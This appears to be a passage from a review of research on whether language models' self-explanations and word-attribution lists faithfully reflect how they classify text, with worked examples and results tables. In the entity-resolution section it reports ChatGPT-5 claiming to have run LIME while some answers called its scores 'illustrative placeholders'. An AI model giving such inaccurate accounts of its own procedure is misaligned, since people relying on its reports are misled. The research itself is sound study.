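Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. Entity resolution is a yes/no text classification task in which a model decides whether two short records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Each model gave an answer, scored the records' features (either whole fields, such as the product name, or single words), and proposed a counterfactual, an edited version of the records that should reverse the answer.

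The study compares a model's scores with its own counterfactual:

top-k overlap = |Δ ∩ Tₖ| / |Δ|

Δ is the set of features that the counterfactual changes, and Tₖ is the set of k features with the highest scores. If the model changes the product name and the price, and only the name is in Tₖ, the overlap is 0.50. Like precision, the overlap is a one-way measure.

Teofili and colleagues used three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. The table gives the range across these prompts, averaged over ten datasets. Its last two rows are for CERTA, an explainer that copies values from other records into the pair and tracks which changes reverse the answer.

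| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.6 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between field rankings from different prompts | 0.61–0.66 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.29–0.66 |
| Top-k overlap, model's own fields | 0.32–0.37 | 0.14–0.36 | 0.01–0.45 |
| Top-k overlap, model's own words | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Top-k overlap, CERTA's fields | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Top-k overlap, CERTA's words | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

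The first row acts as a ceiling for the explainers, much like the agreement between two people. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Claude's value of about 0.35 means that two prompts put roughly a third of the pairs in opposite orders. An explainer can't be expected to closely match a model's ranking that changes that much with the prompt.

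Teofili and colleagues don't state k for the overlap or give a chance level. Elsewhere in the study they used half the fields and five words. If the overlap used the same values, random scores would give an overlap of 0.50 for fields and, judging by the length of the records, about 0.1 for words. The models' own lists would be below chance in every case, and CERTA would be above chance only for fields.

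Overlap below chance suggests that something other than poor self-knowledge is involved. A counterfactual may introduce new words, which can't be among the top words of the original record. It may also change far more than necessary. ChatGPT-5's edits covered 72% to 78% of the total score it had given to fields, though only about a third of the edited fields were in its top k. It may have edited its most important fields along with several unimportant ones, which would explain both figures. By these figures, ChatGPT-5 was the most consistent of the three models on fields, although the paper's text describes Claude as the most consistent.

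High overlap wouldn't prove much either, because the model gives the scores and the counterfactual in the same reply and could fit one to the other. In the preprint, Teofili and colleagues asked each model to describe its procedure for 20 pairs of records. Claude and ChatGPT-5 both described using the scores they had just given to choose which field to edit.

The answers about the scores themselves were less consistent. According to Claude's answers, it had not run LIME but had used a simple rule that gives positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that match. ChatGPT-5's answers usually quoted the LIME formula and claimed to have run it, but some described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". LIME needs many runs, which a single reply can't include. Llama's descriptions changed from one pair to the next. Claude's account was the most plausible, but its consistency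 is not evidence that Claude followed the rule. The published version of the paper omits this experiment.

Teofili and colleagues conclude that explainers are more trustworthy than the models' own explanations. They removed the highest-scoring features in steps and measured the area under the resulting F1 curve, where lower is better. For ChatGPT-5's fields, the area was 0.15 to 0.24 with the model's own scores, 0.03 with CERTA and 0.08 with Lemon, a relative of LIME. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the published numbers appear to contain an error, because all 40 explainer results for Claude's fields are identical to those for ChatGPT-5's words, and all 40 for Llama's fields match those for Llama's words.

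CERTA's counterfactuals reversed the answer every time, while the models' own edits to fields did so 71% to 83% of the time. The comparison favors CERTA because it proposes only changes it has already tested and found to reverse the answer, whereas the models had one attempt and could not check it.

The study also found that Claude's scores were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, at least without worked examples. This result is hard to interpret because of the F1 measure. Deleting the features behind a wrong answer may correct it, which makes the list of features look less faithful. Accuracy has the same problem in the injury-coding experiment's deletion test.

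### Inputs behind an answer and inputs behind its explanation

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same explainer to a model's answer and to the explanation it wrote afterwards, instead of asking the model which words it used. The explainer ranked the input words by how much more likely they made the answer, and then by how much more likely they made the explanation. If the model relied on the same words both times, the two rankings should correlate.

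Admoni and colleagues used multiple-choice questions rather than text classification. They generated five explanations per question, 428,000 in total. In one example about a boat with sails, the model answered "windy". An explanation that wind fills the sails had a correlation of 0.25 with the answer, compared with 0.08 for one that emphasised calm seas. The table shows the average correlations for two Llama models.

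| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, LIME | Llama 3.1 8B, Integrated Gradients | Llama 3.2 3B, LIME | Llama 3.2 3B, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Hard science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Sentence completion (CODAH) | 0.20 | not reported | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The choice of explainer matters far more than the model or the questions. Some of LIME's lower correlation may be noise from its random sampling. Admoni and colleagues don't report how well two LIME runs on the same answer agree, which would have given a ceiling for LIME's correlation.

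Even an honest explanation might not reach a high correlation, because the model was given its chosen answer before it wrote the explanation, and a long explanation contains many words unrelated to the decision. Correlations differed by about 0.01 or less between correct and incorrect answers. Three students who rated a sample of the explanations for plausibility didn't notice the mismatch, and gave the untrained models an average of 2.92 out of 3.

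Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to bring the two rankings closer. For each question, they used the explanations with the highest and lowest correlations as the preferred and rejected texts in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. On the common-sense questions, Llama 3.1's average LIME correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy hardly changed. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the average correlation to 0.11.

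The paper reports the rise from 0.05 to 0.08 as a 57% improvement, but the two rankings were still nearly unrelated. In a smaller check with a Qwen model, the worst explanations improved only from 0.108 to 0.109.

The gains also depended on the explainer. When Admoni and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with Integrated Gradients and tested it with LIME, its average on the common-sense questions stayed at 0.18. The two explainers chose the same one of five explanations as the best match for the answer about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The paper describes this as moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would agree just as often on average. Training a model with one explainer therefore doesn't necessarily make its explanations more faithful in general.

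### Words from two different models

Lists that describe two different models don't have to match. One classifier may rely on "slipped" and another on "fell", and both lists can be completely faithful. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that either list is wrong, though high overlap does show that the models rely on similar words. The injury-coding experiment made this kind of comparison between the regression and ChatGPT.

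Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with the predictive words of two simple classifiers, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. Anyone can read off how much each word or two-word phrase contributes to either classifier's label. For each text, Patil listed up to five terms that supported the classifier's label most strongly and up to five that contradicted it most strongly. Coverage is the share of those terms that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its explanation. These are the results for the logistic regression:

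| Dataset | Supporting terms, correct answers | Supporting terms, wrong answers | Contradicting terms, correct answers | Contradicting terms, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries by type | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News by topic | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews by sentiment | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

The pattern was the same for the support vector machine and for lists of three or seven terms. Longer explanations alone can't account for it, because they would mention more terms of both kinds. Patil suggests that explanations track the predictive words in a text and that explanations of wrong answers cite misleading words more often. He stresses that the comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, since the lists come from other models.

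A simpler explanation for the pattern is that Patil defines supporting and contradicting terms by the label that the simple classifier chose, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. In an invented example, the correct label for a news item about a chip maker's profits is "business". The classifier chooses "business", so "profits" supports its label and "chip" contradicts it. DeepSeek-R1 chooses "science and technology" and cites "chip". This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1's answer, but Patil would count it as a wrong answer that mentions a contradicting term.

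The two models probably choose different labels more often when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong. Any explanation that supports its own label would then mention more contradicting terms on wrong answers, whether or not those terms had misled the model. Patil could check this by separating the texts where the two models chose the same label from the texts where they chose different ones.

The words that a model's explanations share with an explainer may reveal little about which words the model needs to classify a text. On the news items, DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned about half of the regression's supporting terms, but deleting those terms left its accuracy at 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after deleting random ones. The rest of the text probably contained enough other clues to the topic.

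Deleting the contradicting terms raised accuracy to 87.7%. Patil takes this as a sign that the terms had introduced conflicting evidence. However, the regression had picked the terms that counted against its own label, so deleting them would tend to push DeepSeek-R1 towards that label. If the regression was right more often than DeepSeek-R1 on these items, that alone would raise accuracy.

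## Whether shared words show shared reasoning

### What shared words rule out

Two classifiers that rely on the same words have far fewer ways to differ. A simple rule might answer yes or no to the label "fall" according to which words a note contains, ignoring their order. A 20-word note has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of present and absent words. A rule must give an answer for each one, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. If two classifiers depend on both "slipped" and "fell" and on no other words, each must follow one of only ten rules, five of which answer yes when both words are present.

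The five rules include one that requires both words and one that accepts either, and these two give different answers for a note that says "fell" but not "slipped". The calculation also assumes that the lists are faithful and complete. A top-k list shows only which words rank highest, so in practice it excludes fewer rules than the calculation suggests.

Evidence words also help people check decisions. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that developers can confirm that a model relies on the features they intended, and that users can dispute a decision based on unacceptable features. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite film-review classifiers that learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of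 10". Anyone who saw "3" and "10" at the top of the list of evidence words would notice the problem.

Checking the list of words a model relies on is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the list is accurate, one absurd word shows that something is wrong, but a model can rely on sensible words and still combine them badly.

### The same words under different rules

Suppose Rule A scores a review by adding −2 for "not", +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for every other word. Rule B scores "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, but reverses the score of either word when it follows "not". Both rules label a review positive if its score is above zero and negative if it is below.

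For "The soup was not good", Rule A adds −2 for "not" and +1 for "good", which gives −1. Rule B reverses the +1 for "good" and also gives −1. Without "not", both rules give +1, so occlusion gives "not" an attribution score of −1 − 1 = −2 under each. Without "good", Rule A gives −2 and Rule B gives 0, so "good" gets −1 − (−2) = +1 under Rule A and −1 − 0 = −1 under Rule B. The other three words get 0 under both rules.

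Both lists therefore rank "not" first and "good" second, with the same magnitudes. Top-2 agreement is 1.00, and it stays at 1.00 after correcting for chance, since two random pairs of words from a five-word review would share only 0.8 words on average. The lists differ only in the sign of "good", and that difference would be lost if they were unsigned, as lists of highlighted words and gaze words normally are.

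| Phrase in the review | Rule A | Rule B | Occlusion, Rule A | Occlusion, Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 | good +1 | good +1 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | bad −1 | bad −1 |
| not good | −1 | −1 | not −2, good +1 | not −2, good −1 |
| not bad | −3 | +1 | not −2, bad −1 | not +2, bad +1 |

The two rules give "not bad" opposite labels, yet their unsigned word lists match perfectly. Something similar may have happened with the CUT and STRUCK notes in the injury-coding experiment, where readers and the regression shared many words but often assigned different codes.

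Keeping the signs would help here, but the signs depend on the explainer. Under Rule B, "good" adds 1 to the score when "not" is absent and subtracts 1 when it is present, so the Shapley value of "good" is 0. Occlusion instead counts "good" as evidence for the negative label.

Comparing labels as well as words may not reveal the difference either. If every review contains one of these four phrases and only 1% contain "not bad", the rules agree on 99% of labels and on all the top words. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption, discussed in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, researchers using a test set without "not bad" would treat Rules A and B as the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a related result,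 that a simplified explanation can fit a model well on the available data but fail after a modest shift towards rare inputs on which it is wrong.

### Different words under the same rule

Two explainers can also disagree about which words matter when the classifier's reasoning is the same. Suppose a classifier gives a note a score of 1 for "burn" if it contains "burned" or "scalded", and 0 otherwise. In the note "Hand burned, scalded by kettle", deleting just "burned" or just "scalded" leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each of them 0, the same as "hand" and "by". The Shapley value of each is 1/2, because it raises the score by 1 when added before the other and by 0 when added after it.

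Shapley values rank "burned" and "scalded" as the top two words. With occlusion, all the words tie, so the top two could be "hand" and "by". The two lists would then share no words, although they describe the same rule applied to the same note. The retrained CamemBERT classifiers often chose the same label with different top words, so they may have been more alike than their lists suggest.

Redundant words also make faithfulness tests give conflicting results. In a modified version of the example, the presence of "burned", "scalded" or both adds 0.6 to the score and "kettle" adds 0.3, so the full note scores 0.9.

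| One-word list | Score if only this word is kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score if this word is deleted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burned | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| kettle | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Burned" is the better explanation by sufficiency, but "kettle" is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three common measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. To compute their third measure, infidelity, one changes the input at random, adds up the attribution scores of whatever changed, and squares the difference between that total and the change in the model's score.

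Infidelity can rank the same two methods differently depending on which words the test deletes. In the original example without the contribution from "kettle", occlusion correctly predicts that deleting "burned" changes nothing, while Shapley values predict a drop of 1/2, a squared error of 1/4. If the test deletes only one of the two words at a time, occlusion has the lower infidelity, at 0 against 1/4. If it deletes each word alone and both together equally often, Shapley values do better, at 1/6 against 1/3, because they correctly predict that deleting both lowers the score by 1.

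Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice between measures. In the United States, for example, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs reasons that would alter the decision if removed, but a reason can be sufficient for rejection even when removing it would not alter the decision.

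### Changing the text instead of comparing lists

Researchers can compare two rules more directly by editing a text and checking whether the edit changes both classifications in the same way. If two classifiers depend only on "slipped" and "fell", three more versions of the note are enough to identify each rule exactly: one without "slipped", one without "fell" and one without either. Testing k words requires 2ᵏ − 1 extra versions, which is 7 for three words and 1,023 for ten.

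A deletion test needs a control, which the test of ChatGPT's cited words lacked. Fayyaz and colleagues used random words. Hase and colleagues used a tougher control, a random search that tries many sets of words and keeps whichever scores best on the deletion test. They gave it the same computing budget as the explainers, typically 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation. In 9 of 10 comparisons, the random search found word sets with better sufficiency than LIME's, by up to 21.5 percentage points. LIME often did better on comprehensiveness. The search has an unfair advantage in one sense, because it optimises the measure it is judged by. Its success matters for the same reason, since it suggests that a high score on a deletion test may only show that someone looked hard for words that pass it.

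Substitution replaces a word with another instead of leaving a gap. Changing "good" to "bad" in the soup review distinguishes the two rules, because Rule A still labels the review negative but Rule B now labels it positive.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues applied this idea to eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, each model matched each of 100 invented clients to one of 13 financial advisers and cited three of the client's 18 features as the most influential. They measured how necessary a feature was by replacing its value with a very different one and counting how often the model's choice changed. They measured how sufficient it was by keeping it, masking the other 17 and counting how often the choice stayed the same.

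The order in which the models ranked their three features had an average correlation of about 0.35 with each measure. In 57.6% of the comparisons, a feature that the model hadn't cited was more necessary than the weakest one it had cited. If the models had picked three features at random and no scores were tied, this would have happened much more often, in 815 out of 816 cases. The lists clearly contain some information about what influenced the models, but they often leave out something important.

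The models also cited similar features. The overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas two random lists of three would share only a sixth of their features. Pawar and colleagues point out that models can produce similar lists that don't match what influences their classifications.

Their data also contain the pattern from the "burned" and "scalded" example. In the adviser task, rankings of a model's cited features by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so changing a feature that preserves a decision on its own would often not reverse that decision.

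The size of the substitution also matters. In the second task, where models rated how risky a prompt was, replacing the top cited risk with a contrasting one changed the rating 71% of the time, compared with 31% when it was replaced with another example of the same risk. Language models can also change their output for trivial reasons, so a single changed answer is weak evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of removing a comma. Pawar and colleagues ran each modified input three times.

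### The objection that deletion creates unnatural texts

Classifiers learn from complete texts, so a text with missing or masked words may be unlike anything in their training data. Their output may then depend on how they handle unfamiliar inputs as well as on which words are missing or masked.

This effect can be large in prompted models. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had three models sort 200 food recall notices into six kinds of hazard, then masked the words in steps until none were left. For fully masked notices, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, always answered "biological". Gemma 7B answered "foreign bodies" 92% of the time, and Llama 3 8B replied that the text was missing 83% of the time. Gemma 2B had already labelled 30% of the complete notices "biological", so masking every word couldn't change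 its answer for those notices.

Hase and colleagues argue that a classifier's response to masked text may reflect its random starting weights rather than what it learned from its data. Deleting a word does cause the change in that classifier's output, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned. In the paper's example, a classifier learns the sentiment of individual words. Masking its one-word input leaves only the mask, which never appeared in training, so nothing in the data determined how the classifier responds to it.

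They solve this by also training classifiers on incomplete texts. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Explanations then scored worse on the deletion tests. On one question-answering dataset, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search dropped from 56 to 32 points. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from giving an ordinary classifier unfamiliar inputs, which easily lower its confidence. However, the solution only explains a classifier trained in the new way, so researchers can't apply it to a commercial model that they can only prompt.

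Another reply is to fill the gaps with realistic words. This can work worse than other methods, perhaps because the new words add evidence of their own. When Hase and colleagues averaged a classifier's predictions over words that were likely under a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best alternative. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes whole concepts in a question instead of single words, and checks whether the concepts that most affect a model's answer also appear in its explanation.

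Realistic replacements raise the question of which texts count as realistic. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses a definition that makes this explicit. The sufficiency of an explanation is the probability that the model gives the same output for another input to which the explanation applies:

sufficiency = P(f(z) = f(x) | the explanation applies to z)

Here x is the original text and z is drawn from some chosen collection. Suppose Rule B labels a review positive and the explanation is that the review contains "good". If "not" comes before "good" in 2% of the reviews that contain "good" and no other sentiment word, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.98. With the same rule and explanation, sufficiency falls to 0.60 in a collection of complaints where "not" comes before "good" in 40% of such texts.

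Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that unless an explanation completely determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. A deletion test still involves choosing a distribution, because texts with words deleted are themselves an unusual distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the model supply the distribution of inputs. The model explains its output and, in response to a second prompt, writes other inputs that would fit the explanation. It then answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new outputs with the original. They call this setting favourable because the model is judged only on inputs from its own distribution, but its explanations were still generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did little better.

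This approach avoids unnatural gaps, but a model could fail because it is bad at inventing inputs. It also tests free-text explanations, which, unlike a list of evidence words, can describe how words combine.

### Classifiers trained on planted cue words

Deletion tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which words a classifier really used. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting cue words in the training data. They added made-up words to copies of real texts, gave each copy the label that the cue dictated, and mixed these copies with the originals, enlarging the dataset by 20%. There were three kinds of cue:

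- a single word that determines the label
- a word that determines the label only if another particular word is also present
- a pair of words whose order determines the label

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cue. On new texts whose labels depended on it, classifiers trained with the cue were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained without it were right half the time, as guessing would be. The correct list of evidence words is therefore known, and an explainer's precision is the share of its top words that are cue words. These are the results for film-review sentences with an average of 20 tokens, using BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

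| Explainer and classifier | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME with 3,000 samples, BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Size of the gradient, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME with 3,000 samples, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

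The best explainer for one network can be among the worst for the other. For BERT, gradient times input missed the cue 71% of the time even when a single word determined the classification. Implementation details also matter. Averaging BERT's gradient over the numbers that represent a word, instead of taking the gradient's size, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets.

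The ordered pair also reproduces the problem with "not good" in a trained classifier. The classifier learns that a text containing the planted words X and Y is negative if X comes first and positive if Y comes first. A second classifier could learn the reverse. A perfect explainer would list X and Y for both classifiers on every such text, so their top-2 agreement would be 1.00 even though they would disagree on every label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores don't reveal a model's logic or how its inputs interact.

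Planted words are unusually easy to find, because they appear nowhere in the original data and completely determine the label. An explainer that finds them might still miss a word such as "fell", which is one clue among several. The results also come from only one training run per classifier.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) extended the idea to language models in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edited models to create pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other unfaithful, then checked whether existing measures of faithfulness scored the faithful one higher. All the measures they tested often did no better than chance. The explanations were written in sentences, so the result doesn't transfer directly to word lists, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single measure.

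Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences instead of words. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth choosing between two flats. Each character weighed five attributes, including ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and 100 that never appeared in the training data. The models' later choices suggested that they had learned these weights well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

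| Correlation with the weights behind the models' choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reported before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The practice used half of the characters and the test used the other half. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense, and they couldn't look back at their choices. This is the best evidence here that a language model's account of its decisions can contain information about them. The account is far from complete, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variance. The planted rule was also a weighted sum, like Rule A, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can report that one word reverses the effect of another.

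### Cited words that match human judgement

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The words the models cited to explain their classifications largely correlated with human judgement but didn't fully or accurately follow the models' decision process. The paper describes such lists of words as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

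In 2024 experiments by Randl and colleagues on the food recall notices, the words the models cited correlated both with the words experts had marked and with gradient times input. One or two words, such as "salmonella", usually identify the hazard in these notices. On excerpts from film reviews, the cited words still matched people's to varying degrees but did not correlate with the three explainers applied to the models' internal calculations. Randl and colleagues argue that the correlation on the recall notices was therefore indirect, since every method finds an obvious keyword.

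The words the models cited did about as well in the deletion tests as the words the explainers picked. So did the words people had marked, even though those people had no access to the models. Randl and colleagues conclude that the cited words pass the tests because they mimic human judgement. That is plausible, but a lack of correlation with three explainers is not strong evidence that the cited words are wrong, since explainers can fail badly even on planted cues.

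Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, provide evidence for and against treating shared words as a sign of shared reasoning. They asked each of ten Llama and Qwen models to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse its own classification, then to classify the edited text. They also measured what share of the edits fell within passages people had highlighted.

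Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of the model's edits that reversed the classification. Model size also had a correlation of 0.78 with the share of edits that fell on words people had highlighted. This supports the view that a model's agreement with people and its ability to identify the words behind its own decisions can improve together, though larger models may simply be better at language tasks in general.

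But when Kalyvas and colleagues changed the prompt so that the models named their key evidence before editing it, the edits matched people's highlights better and reversed fewer classifications. Measuring only the overlap with people would therefore have favored the less faithful prompt.

Even an edit that reverses the label may reveal little about which words mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a trade-off between reversing the label and keeping the edit small. Without instructions to keep edits small, models tend to make changes so large that a reversal is trivial, such as rewriting a negative review as a very positive one.

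### How well people read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show it better than a list of words does. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

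Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each with four sentences to choose from, only one of which had an influence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of the questions. People therefore agreed with each other about the reasoning far more than they agreed with the removal test.

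People were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. Scoring below chance means they were drawn to particular wrong answers rather than just guessing.

Some of those answers may have been reasonable. In one example, a runner does 60-metre sprints and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gives the same distance, but removing it has no effect, and the answer counted as correct is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The distance also appears in the problem, so the model can get it from either place, just as the classifier can use either "burned" or "scalded". A test that removes one sentence at a time misses such sources. Levy and colleagues have shown that people can't predict the result of this test, but people may still understand where the model's information comes from.

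### People's reports about themselves

Highlighted words are self-reports too, and people may be wrong about what influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

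Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people don't know what caused a choice, they explain it with common ideas about what plausibly would, which is why outsiders often offer the same explanations. Randl and colleagues suspect that language models do something very similar. A reader who highlights "slipped" and a model that cites it may both be using a widely shared idea of which words go with falls. Their lists would then match even if neither had relied on the word. High agreement between two annotators has the same weakness, so a human ceiling shows how consistently people report their reasons, not how accurately.

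But Plunkett and colleagues cite recent research in which people sometimes explained their decisions accurately. Readers may also find it easier to explain how they classified a short note than why they chose a pair of stockings, because the relevant words are on the page and they know what the categories mean.

Researchers could test this with the methods they use on models. They could show one group of readers the accident note and another the same note without "slipped", and see whether the second group chose "fall" less often. They would need different readers for each version because people, unlike a model in a new session, remember the original. A third group could read the note with "jumped" in place of "slipped". If the readers' labels and the model's changed in the same way across many such edits, that would be much better evidence of shared reasoning than any overlap between their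 word lists.
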